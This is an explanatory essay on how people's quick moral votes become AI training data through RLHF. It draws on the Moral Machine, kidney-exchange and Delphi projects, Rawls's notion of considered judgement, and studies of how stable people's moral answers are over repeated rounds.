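# Whether deliberation changes the moral judgements used to train AI

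## How people's moral votes become training data

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgements. People pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark a reply as harmful or harmless, or choose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Developers then use these choices to shape how a system behaves. Some of the choices are moral, and people usually make them once, alone and quickly. A moral choice or rating collected this way, with no discussion and with each person asked only once, is a *single-round vote*. If the case is imagined and the answer affects no one, it is also a *hypothetical choice*.

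Such a vote may differ from a *considered judgement*, the verdict a person holds after learning the relevant facts, hearing opposing reasons and having time to think. Deliberation, the weighing of reasons before judging, is supposed to produce considered judgements. If it often changes people's verdicts, a model trained on single-round votes learns verdicts that many of the voters would not stand by. If it seldom does, the quick votes are an adequate substitute. Even a large change would not show whether the later verdicts are better than the earlier ones, or whether they still represent the wider public rather than only the few who took part in the discussion.

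### From a click to a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers usually bring human judgements into one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant paradigm for aligning large language models with human values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores.

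The training data starts as *preference data*, records of which of two or more options people chose. A typical record holds a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the one they rejected. Some datasets also include rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these labels are not ground truth in the way that the labels of a mathematical dataset are, because raters work under instructions and time pressure, within a culture and often on an ambiguous task, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

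Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. Answer A advises telling her and answer B advises staying out of it. A hundred raters read both; 70 pick A and 30 pick B. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns counts like these into scores. It gives each option a positive strength, here a and b, and sets the chance that a rater picks A at

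P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Developers of language models work with the logarithms of the strengths, so that only the gap between two scores matters. Writing d for the score of A minus the score of B, the same formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For this to equal 0.7, e^d must equal 0.7/0.3, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A tied vote gives a gap of 0, and a vote of 90 to 10 gives a gap of about 2.2. The scores have no natural zero, so 0.85 against 0 and 10.85 against 10 yield the same prediction. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a proxy drawn from comparisons, not an absolute measurement.

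A *reward model* learns to produce such scores from preference data. It is commonly a language model with a small added part that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. During training, each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater picked. In the example, the average penalty per vote is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.95 at an overconfident gap of 3, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of 0.85. Training therefore pushes the gap towards 0.85. Real datasets seldom hold a hundred votes on one pair, so the reward model has to find patterns across many prompts and apply them to answers that no person has rated.

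The number 0.85 comes out the same whether 70 people firmly hold that one should tell the friend and 30 firmly hold the opposite, or all 100 are unsure and would each choose telling the friend seven times in ten. A tally of one answer per person therefore cannot distinguish disagreement from indecision.

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this would reward any trick that raises the score, so developers penalise the language model for drifting from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) names two algorithms in common use, PPO and GRPO, and a shortcut called DPO, which tunes the language model directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward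 model.

Tuning can change a vote share. In the ideal solution of the tuning problem, the odds of A against B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal chances. With β at 1, the tuned model picks A over B 70% of the time, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the odds become (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never picks B. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution, but a weak penalty can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in a model. It then matters a good deal whether 70% of raters would still choose A after an hour's thought.

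### Three early systems built on moral votes

Between 2016 and 2021, three research projects applied this kind of reasoning to explicitly moral questions. None was a commercial chatbot, but they show how a system can be built on people's votes.

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors judged crashes of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Each session showed 13 dilemmas, and in each the visitor chose which of two groups should die. The groups varied in size and drew on twenty kinds of character, among them pregnant women, female doctors, male athletes and dogs. The site also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. As *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts, Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the site, described its original purpose as purely descriptive: it was to show what people prefer.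 (Whether forced choices of this sort can show that is disputed.)

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using the same data to automate decisions. They argued that philosophers have not agreed on true ethical principles, but a machine can still decide by aggregating people's opinions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. For each voter, they used the Thurstone-Mosteller model to estimate 23 weights, one for each feature of an outcome. This model is older than Bradley-Terry and uses a very similar S-shaped curve, derived from the bell curve. They then averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. Faced with a dilemma, the car would score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score. The team proved that, in their model, this outcome also wins or ties for first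 under plurality voting, Borda count and most other familiar voting rules. They reserved the procedure for cases in which every technical means of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle the choice.

On choices between two outcomes, the averaged model agreed with the full set of voter models 98.2% of the time. This shows that averaging loses little, but it doesn't measure how well the system matches real voters, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million would have chosen in the test cases, as the team acknowledged. The individual models also had a weak basis, since each rested on about 14 answers. The team's simulations, which had fewer features to learn, reached 84.3% accuracy with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

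Noothigattu and colleagues also conceded that visitors to the site may have been poorly informed or may not have thought for long. They expected averaging to cancel out much of this noise, which it does when people's errors point in different directions. But if haste or missing information pushes most people the same way, averaging does not remove that shared error, however many people vote. The defence therefore depends on whether people's errors mostly point the same way, which the Moral Machine data cannot show. The team contrasted the site with a related project at a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered as many as 100 comparisons each. Those voters knew the subject, and models of them predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

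The second project concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Algorithms work out the swaps, and sometimes several sets of swaps would save the same number of people. To break such ties, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the judgements of members of the public recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

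The researchers first asked 100 people which traits of a patient should count and which should not. Age, which the instructions had given as an example, was most often named as a trait that should count, with 80 mentions, ahead of health matters within a person's control (53) and other health problems (44). From these traits the researchers created eight imaginary patients, each aged 30 or 70, drinking rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people then judged who should get the kidney in all 28 possible pairs. They took an average of seven minutes, including reading the introduction, or at most 15 seconds per decision on average.

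The Bradley-Terry model turned the 8,092 answers into weights. The young, healthy patient who drank rarely received 1.00, the same patient with cancer in remission 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer 0.003. By the formula above, the first two weights mean that about 81% of choices between those two patients went to the healthier one. Both research teams warned against the mistake of concluding that her life is worth four times as much. In simulations of five years of matching, using the weights barely changed the total number of transplants, but the most favoured type of patient got a kidney nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order made almost no difference.

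Freedman and colleagues did not propose using these weights on real patients. They wrote that a real system would need input from patients, donors and surgeons, and that whoever made the judgements should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Their respondents had no such advice. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objected that a single set of weights also hides disagreement, since some respondents preferred patients whom the weights rank lower. She proposed drawing a new set of weights from the full spread of respondents' opinions each time a patient-donor pair joins the pool.

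Delphi, the third project, covered everyday situations rather than a narrow set of cases. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements so that a user could type in almost any act and get a verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On judgements held back from training, it matched the crowd's answer 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model. As with the Moral Machine system, this figure measures agreement with the votes. The team reported pervasive biases and inconsistencies, which the public could test for in an online demonstration that received more than four million queries.

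Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as only half of a moral method, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's method sometimes corrects a theory to fit common moral opinion and sometimes rejects common opinion because it fails the demands of justice. Delphi supplied the common opinion. During its training, nobody went back to the people who had given the judgements to ask whether they still agreed with them.

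The other two projects had the same gap. Their participants answered each question once, at a screen, with nobody to argue against them. Each case was a line of text or a picture, and the participants had no stake in it.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Preference ratings are now only one part of how models are trained after the initial phase. Lambert, whose book is current to September 2026, describes this later training as a mixture of example answers to imitate, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. He also describes a shift from human-made to machine-made data. The label on a pair of answers may come from a crowd worker, an expert, another AI system or an automatic check. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

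Raters still make moral judgements, though these are mostly not called that. Ghafouri and colleagues write that raters' tasks include evaluating harmfulness, political neutrality, appropriateness, emotional support and controversial advice. They argue that the process assumes each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They find this plausible when the choice is between a clear answer and a muddled one, but doubt it for contested questions of value. When an AI system replaces the rater, the same question applies to the people who wrote its instructions or supplied the data it learned from. Some companies have asked members of the public to help write such instructions.

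### Deliberation among people, and "deliberative alignment"

Political scientists have developed ways of consulting the public that include steps missing from a single-round vote. Most use a *mini-public*, a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot or stratified sampling, who learn about an issue and discuss it.

In a *deliberative poll*, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, and answers the questionnaire again. The participants do not have to agree. Researchers then compare their private answers from before and after.

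A *citizens' assembly* runs for longer, over several weekends or months. Its members hear from experts and advocates, discuss what they have heard, and vote on joint recommendations, usually for a government or parliament. The assembly produces a collective position, and its organisers need not measure what each member thought at the start.

Both differ from "deliberative alignment", a training method that OpenAI published in December 2024. Developers using it teach a model the text of written safety rules and train it to reason through the relevant ones before it answers. The model does the reasoning, and no group of people discusses the case. The method doesn't specify how the rules are written, so they could in principle come from a citizens' assembly or a single employee.

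## What a considered judgement is and why it might count for more

John Rawls, from whom the Delphi team took its idea of a moral method, gave "considered judgement" its standard philosophical meaning. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to test moral principles against the verdicts of sensible people, so he had to say which people and which verdicts. A competent judge, on his account, has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, stays open to changing her mind and weighs each party's interests as if they were her own. Her verdict counts as considered if it meets seven conditions:

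- She will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- She does not stand to gain personally.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one that is not especially hard.
- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- She feels certain of her verdict.
- Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
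- She did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical theory, since nobody can test a principle against verdicts that people derived from it.

Rawls does not list haste among the things that disqualify a judgement, although a careful inquiry and a fair hearing take time. Visitors to the Moral Machine website easily met his first two conditions, because their answers could not help or hurt them. They failed the third, which excludes all hypothetical cases, because Rawls wanted judgements on problems that people knew from life and had been able to reflect on. By his 1951 standard, none of the millions of votes on imaginary crashes is a considered judgement.

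Rawls's 1971 definition was looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it requires that the person have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. This excludes judgements she makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain. It allows judgements about imagined cases, which philosophers who use this method constantly argue from.

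For Rawls, considered judgements were only a starting point. A person compares them with general principles and revises whichever seems less credible, until the two agree. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*. In one of his examples, people blame someone for a character trait that the person could not have changed by choice. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they often withdraw the blame and keep the rule. People reach a *narrow* equilibrium by only making their existing opinions consistent. To reach a *wide* one, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change their views substantially. Nobody fully reaches wide equilibrium, because that would require examining every relevant argument.

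Rawls's full list of conditions is too demanding for studying whether deliberation changes verdicts. It requires confidence and agreement among competent judges, so a divided citizens' assembly would produce no considered judgements. The simpler definition used so far avoids this problem because it requires only that people have the facts, opposing reasons and time. Studies can then test whether people become more certain or agree more.

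### Considered, stable, informed, shared and correct

Suppose Anna must choose which of two patients gets a donated kidney. The patients are alike except that one has had skin cancer, now in remission. Asked on ten different days, she always picks the patient who has not had cancer, because she believes this cancer nearly always comes back. Her verdict is stable but misinformed. A doctor then shows her the survival figures, and she answers again on the spot. Her verdict is now informed, but she has heard no argument against it and has had no time to weigh one. If a thousand people made her first choice because of the same mistaken belief, they would agree, but none of their judgements would be considered.

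Suppose Anna and her neighbour Ben study the figures, hear a surgeon and a former cancer patient argue opposite sides, and think for a week. Anna decides that even a small difference in expected survival should settle the matter. Ben decides that the difference is so small that the choice should be made by coin toss. Both judgements are considered, but there is no consensus, and at most one of them can be correct. A month later Ben goes through the same material and sides with Anna, so his judgement was considered both times but not stable. A survey respondent who clicked at random may have picked the correct answer without considering the question at all.

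The difference between a considered judgement and a correct one matters most for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that someone can meet all of Rawls's 1971 conditions for considered judgement and still be grossly and confidently mistaken. Some philosophers would therefore start only from justified beliefs. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this restriction because they expect reflection to show which beliefs are justified.

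### The argument in four claims

The case for training AI systems on considered judgements can be set out as four claims:

1. An AI system's moral behaviour should answer to people's judgements.
2. Where a person's first and considered verdicts differ, the considered one represents her better.
3. Deliberation produces considered verdicts.
4. The considered verdicts of a sample can stand for those of the public.

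Together they give developers a reason to prefer the verdicts of a deliberating sample to single-round votes, provided the two often differ.

The first claim is about what ought to happen, so no experiment can establish it. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) defend it from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. They argue that whoever sets the goals of the most powerful systems largely determines that future, so humanity has to set those goals itself. They concede that this argument will not persuade anyone who would rather hand control to a superior machine.

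Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) offer a more modest defence in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. No moral theory is generally accepted, so engineers cannot simply program one in. Moral theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, whose answers, like other people's, change with the wording of a case. And in a democracy, public support is at least one reason for a policy.

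Savulescu and his co-authors quote two opponents of relying on public moral opinion. The bioethicist John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless", and the philosopher Peter Singer traces many moral intuitions to discarded religions and outdated customs and thinks it best to forget them. Large majorities have also been wrong, as when they believed that women were naturally subordinate to men. These objections are strongest against raw opinion, so someone who accepts them but still wants public input has a reason to ask for considered judgements. The objections still apply to considered judgements, though, because people have also defended prejudices at length and with care. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that individual preferences may be the wrong basis for some AI systems. A system used in a hospital, for example, may need to follow the norms of the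 medical professions, which a collection of personal preferences may not include.

The second claim depends partly on what "represents" means and partly on facts, such as which verdict a person stands by later, which one fits her other commitments, and which one she acts on. Konya and colleagues borrow from Thomas Hobbes, who defined the will as the last desire or aversion before an act. They take a person's will to be the final deliberate judgements that determine her voluntary actions. This makes the claim true almost by definition, but only for judgements that guide conduct, which excludes a view that someone adopts in a weekend discussion and then ignores.

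The third claim needs experiments. Researchers have to compare answers before and after deliberation, ideally with a control group that did not deliberate. They also have to check that participants learned the facts and heard the other side, since tiredness or a domineering neighbour can change an answer too. For the fourth, the evidence is how organisers drew the sample, who dropped out, and whether a second sample would reach similar verdicts. (Some critics object on principle that no sample can speak for people who have not deliberated.)

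### Three hard cases for the second claim

Clara believes that employers should not read their staff's private messages. A skilled debater tells her that reading them does no harm to people with nothing to hide. She cannot find the flaw in this argument, so she gives up her view. The debater does not seem to have brought her closer to what she really thinks.

One reply is that Clara has not finished considering. Once someone points out that people keep plenty of innocent things private, she may well return to her first view. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that initially credible commitments deserve some presumption in their favour, and that people should give them up only for a reason. Rawls hoped that when a principle overturns a conviction, people could also explain where the conviction came from, such as a factual mistake or a narrow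 bias. The debater gave Clara no such explanation of her first view.

But if she hears every reply and stays persuaded, a defender of the second claim must accept that the new verdict represents her, even if it is worse than the old one. I think this is right, but it means the four claims alone don't assure us that an AI system trained on considered judgements will behave better. For that, we also need evidence that deliberation tends to improve verdicts, and criteria for telling a legitimate change of mind from giving in to pressure.

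In the second case, from around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave students a story about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students called this wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they often agreed, ran out of reasons and kept their verdict. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as a sign that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, a person's "considered" verdict may be the same as their first one, with better arguments for it.

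Rawls's definition can cover these students. In 1951 he wrote that a considered judgement states a felt preference in view of the facts, without supplying reasons, and that finding the principles behind it is a separate task. A student who hears the objections and still thinks the act wrong has not changed their verdict, so there is no conflict for the second claim to resolve. The finding is also disputed. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow, and someone who suspects harm does have a reason. Haidt's account is a bigger problem for the third claim. If people mostly find reasons after reaching a verdict, hearing more reasons should change few verdicts, and experiments can test that.

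The third case concerns Rawls's rule that hesitant judgements do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with confident far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Under the rule, only the far-right commitments count, even though the person might have found good support for the hesitant judgements on reflection. The natural fix is to include hesitant judgements and decide on reflection which to keep. Developers who kept only the answers their raters felt sure of would also risk discarding judgements that reflection might have supported.

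### How far to idealise

More time, more facts and better opponents would have protected Clara better. But each added condition moves the judgement further from anything a real person has thought. The main proposals differ in how many conditions they add.

James Fishkin uses deliberative polls to try to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had good conditions for thinking about it. A few days of briefing and discussion are far from ideal conditions, but actual people gave the resulting verdicts.

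Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy go much further. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. This adviser is hypothetical, so nobody can ask her what she wants. She may also differ so much from the person she advises that it is unclear why her wishes should carry authority.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that a future AI system should do this kind of idealising for all of humanity. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his illustration, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would give him what he wants, though not what he asked for. An AI system following the proposal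 would make far more ambitious corrections of this sort, and would act only where people's predicted wishes converge. Konya and colleagues instead count everyone's final judgements, whether or not they converge, so they need a rule for combining them, but they do not commit to one.

Fred can open box B and see that the correction was right, but there may be no comparable way to check the answer to a moral question. Two equally reasonable ways of extrapolating someone's views might reach different conclusions, for example because they present the same arguments in a different order, and there would be no actual verdict to show which was right. The proposal also depends on a machine that can predict human reflection accurately, so developers cannot use it to check the data they collect now.

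Savulescu and colleagues designed *collective reflective equilibrium in practice* for policymakers who have large surveys and must make a decision. In Rawls's method, as philosophers usually practise it, one person repeatedly adjusts her own judgements and principles. In the collective procedure, the public supplies the judgements, a group of deliberators compares them with principles, and the process ends in a policy after a limited number of rounds.

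Policymakers first discard survey answers that depend on mood, wording or question order. They also check that respondents represent the population, understand the issue and have ample time to reflect, and where possible they compare answers with behaviour. In one set of surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. In the second step, deliberators, who may include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, compare the remaining preferences with the leading moral theories. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it. They discard any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can contribute to this step.

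Savulescu and colleagues tried the procedure on the Moral Machine votes. They rejected visitors' preference for saving women over men because it conflicts with utilitarian, contractualist and Kantian ethics. They kept the preference for saving more people, which utilitarians accept directly. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask what people would choose if they did not know which person in the case they would be. Suppose one sailor is in one lifeboat and five are in another. Savulescu (2025) calculates in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that a policy of rescuing the five gives each a 5/6 chance of survival. A coin toss would give each a 1/2 chance. A strict egalitarian would still toss the coin, but only 2 of 109 people did so in a survey Savulescu helped run.

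The screening in this trial was lenient. The visitors were self-selected and disproportionately young men. Savulescu and colleagues concluded that the votes came close enough to considered judgements because the roughly 490,000 people who gave personal details showed the same nine preferences across age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. This conclusion does not follow from the checks, which show only that the preferences were widespread and did not depend on the format. The checks cannot show what visitors would have chosen after hearing objections, and nothing on the site ensured the ample time for reflection that the procedure requires.

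The second step also leaves room for discretion. Savulescu and colleagues don't say how to treat a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, and Savulescu admitted four years later that it was still not clear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition. He describes a choice between treating a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old, each of whom would live another 20 years if treated. The public strongly favours the younger patient. Utilitarianism does not support this preference, since the benefit is equal, but an argument from desert does, because the younger patient has had less of life. If enough theories are considered, most popular preferences will be supported by at least one of them.

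### A survey on reflection as a way to settle disputes

All these proposals could produce verdicts that many people reject. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, asked whether people would accept such verdicts anyway. They surveyed about 1,000 US Mechanical Turk workers, who were not a representative sample of the country.

The respondents disagreed about eight moral issues, and most did not expect to change their minds. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of respondents thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change a moral belief in the next ten years. The respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody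 tested those predictions by presenting them with new evidence or arguments. The researchers used free-text answers from earlier rounds to choose which facts to ask about, but noted that the respondents' beliefs might not have depended on those facts.

Respondents were much more willing to accept procedures. They rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy: democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, thinking for a long time, maximising happiness, maximising consent, relying on world-class experts, and relying on friends and family. On average they approved of all seven, though only weakly of the last two. Approval rose when they then imagined a future society whose members were far cleverer, better educated and well-meaning. It fell when the procedure's conclusion contradicted their own beliefs, and fell again when it contradicted their view on abortion. Even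 then, average approval stayed positive for every procedure except relying on friends and family.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe read this as mild evidence that the public would support AI systems aligned to a process of reflection rather than to particular moral beliefs. They gave two reasons for caution. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, and most respondents in this survey expected the procedures to move towards their own views. That expectation explains only part of the approval, since its correlation with approval was below 0.5 for every procedure. In a second survey, designed to undermine the first, support weakened when the people making the decisions held moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's, as they often do in real disputes.

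Accepting a policy is also different from seeing it as one's own considered view. A voter can obey a law she opposed without changing her mind, so the survey is better evidence of whether people would tolerate the outcome of deliberation than of whether that outcome would represent them. The survey's answers are also single-round votes about an imagined society, so anyone who distrusts such votes on driverless cars has the same reason to distrust them here.

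## Whether people give the same moral verdict twice

To measure how deliberation changes people's verdicts, researchers first need to know how much those verdicts change without it. *Response instability* is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. If moral answers are very unstable, a single-round vote depends partly on the voter's view and partly on when they were asked.

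The simplest way to measure instability is to ask everyone twice and count how many switch. With more rounds, researchers can compare each answer with the one that person gives most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is then 80% stable, or 20% unstable. The two methods give different figures for the same person. If this person's answers vary at random, any two of them will differ 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 for A then B, plus the same for B then A). Counting departures from the usual answer also makes erratic people look steadier than they are. Someone who tosses a coin in each of ten rounds will usually pick one patient more often by luck, and will score about 62% stable on average rather than 50%.

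### Up to ten rounds of kidney choices

Freedman and colleagues presented their kidney choices to each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave similar choices to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients, including six pairs that were repeated in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and reordered their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

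Some of the repeated pairs were easy. In one from the second study, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 10, and A could work 30 hours a week afterwards while B could not work at all. Participants chose A 99.7% of the time. Another pair split them almost evenly, with A chosen 52.9% of the time. In that pair, B would gain 20 years and A only 10, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

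Stability on the easy pairs was at least 99% in both studies. On the three contested pairs in the second study, it was between 86% and 88%. Only one pair in the first study really divided people, and its stability was about 90%. The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial cases at 10 to 18%, but the results for these four pairs range from 10 to 14%. These figures are averages, and individuals varied widely. Some were no more consistent than chance on a contested pair, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same verdict every time on every pair.

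Asking people the same question more than once can distinguish disagreement from indecision, which a single tally cannot do. If everyone had been undecided about the evenly split pair, stability would have been around 60%. It was 86%, so most of the split came from people who disagreed with one another and stuck to their own answers.

Misclicks explain little of the inconsistency. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste does not explain it either. Stability was 92.1% among answers that took nine seconds or more, compared with 93.1% among all answers to the repeated pairs. On the contested pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice were slower than the usual answers. For the evenly split pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answers.

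Boerstler and colleagues' best explanation for why people changed their answers was that some choices were close calls. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers more often when their own scores for the two patients were close. The number of details that differed between the patients mattered much less, since one of the easy pairs differed on as many details as the contested ones. Hard cases probably cause both slow answers and changed ones, so the link between them does not mean that thinking longer makes an answer worse. But a slow answer is not necessarily a considered one, and a developer who kept only slow answers because they seemed thoughtful would end up with a larger share of close calls.

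A person can give different answers to a close call without changing their view. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves will not be indifferent to the outcome.

To look beyond the six repeated pairs, the team also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often the predictions of models of the same person matched across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study they matched about 80% of the time on average, only six percentage points more than the predictions of models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers. When the researchers simulated a participant who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions from different sessions still matched only 89% of the time.

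### Four patterns of change

These samples were small. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with more people and fewer sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 of those who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. People who come back several times to compare kidney patients may be more careful than those who drop out, so typical raters' judgements could be less stable than this group's.

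Each patient now had eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs and was lowest where nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Slower answers again tended to be less stable, though the link was modest.

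Keswani and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weights behind the answers had moved as well. This gave them four groups:

- 147 people gave steady answers and had steady models. They relied on few features from the start, and leaned more and more on the one they cared about most.
- 49 people gave steady answers although their models shifted. They began with more features and narrowed them down.
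- 55 people gave unsteady answers but had steady models. They weighed many features throughout.
- 153 people were unsteady in both respects. They also weighed many features, and the weights moved a good deal between sessions.

The sizes of these groups are little evidence of how many people are unstable in any absolute sense. The researchers set the cutoffs at the median, so about half the participants had to count as unstable, however stable the sample was.

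The narrowing in the first two groups has at least two possible causes. Tired people may fall back on one feature to get through the task, or people may work out over many choices what matters to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. A developer would want to ignore answers caused by fatigue and follow a real change of mind, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot separate the two, and that researchers also need people's reasons.

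Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unsteady in both respects than for the group steady in both. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, since no model can match two opposite answers to the same question.

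The researchers also tested how the models' accuracy changed as time passed after training. For the least steady group, errors rose in three of four tests. Random variation at a constant rate would have kept errors level, so either these people's priorities were changing or their answers were becoming more erratic. In both cases, a model trained on one session becomes less accurate for them over time.

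Giving a model a measure of how stable each person's choices are does not seem to make it much more accurate. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added a stability score to models of a group's choices about who should get a kidney. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and in some models it fell.

### The same dilemmas a week later

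Most people are unfamiliar with kidney allocation, so the wavering might be specific to that subject. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated six of these on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with a neutral midpoint. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed.

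On average, 49% of the 288 people in the analysis rated a given dilemma differently the second time. Most of these changes were small or stayed on the same side of the midpoint. But 14% of people crossed the midpoint (8% to 20% depending on the dilemma), and their ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points. Over half of the participants (54%) crossed it on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the crossings did not come from just a few careless people.

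The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept their positions relative to one another perfectly. Earlier studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate their agreement with general moral statements, found correlations between 0.46 and 0.82. So ratings of sacrificial dilemmas do not appear unusually unstable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to test whether people had changed their ratings for good reasons, having thought about the cases during the week. If they had, most of the new verdicts should have lasted, but those who had switched sides between the first two rounds were much more likely than the others to switch again. Only 16% of participants said thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for less than a fifth of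 the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch.

The researchers acknowledge that the survey may partly explain the inconsistency, because people might have stable views about real cases but answer carelessly about imaginary ones. This would still be a problem for someone training a model, because the model learns from the answers.

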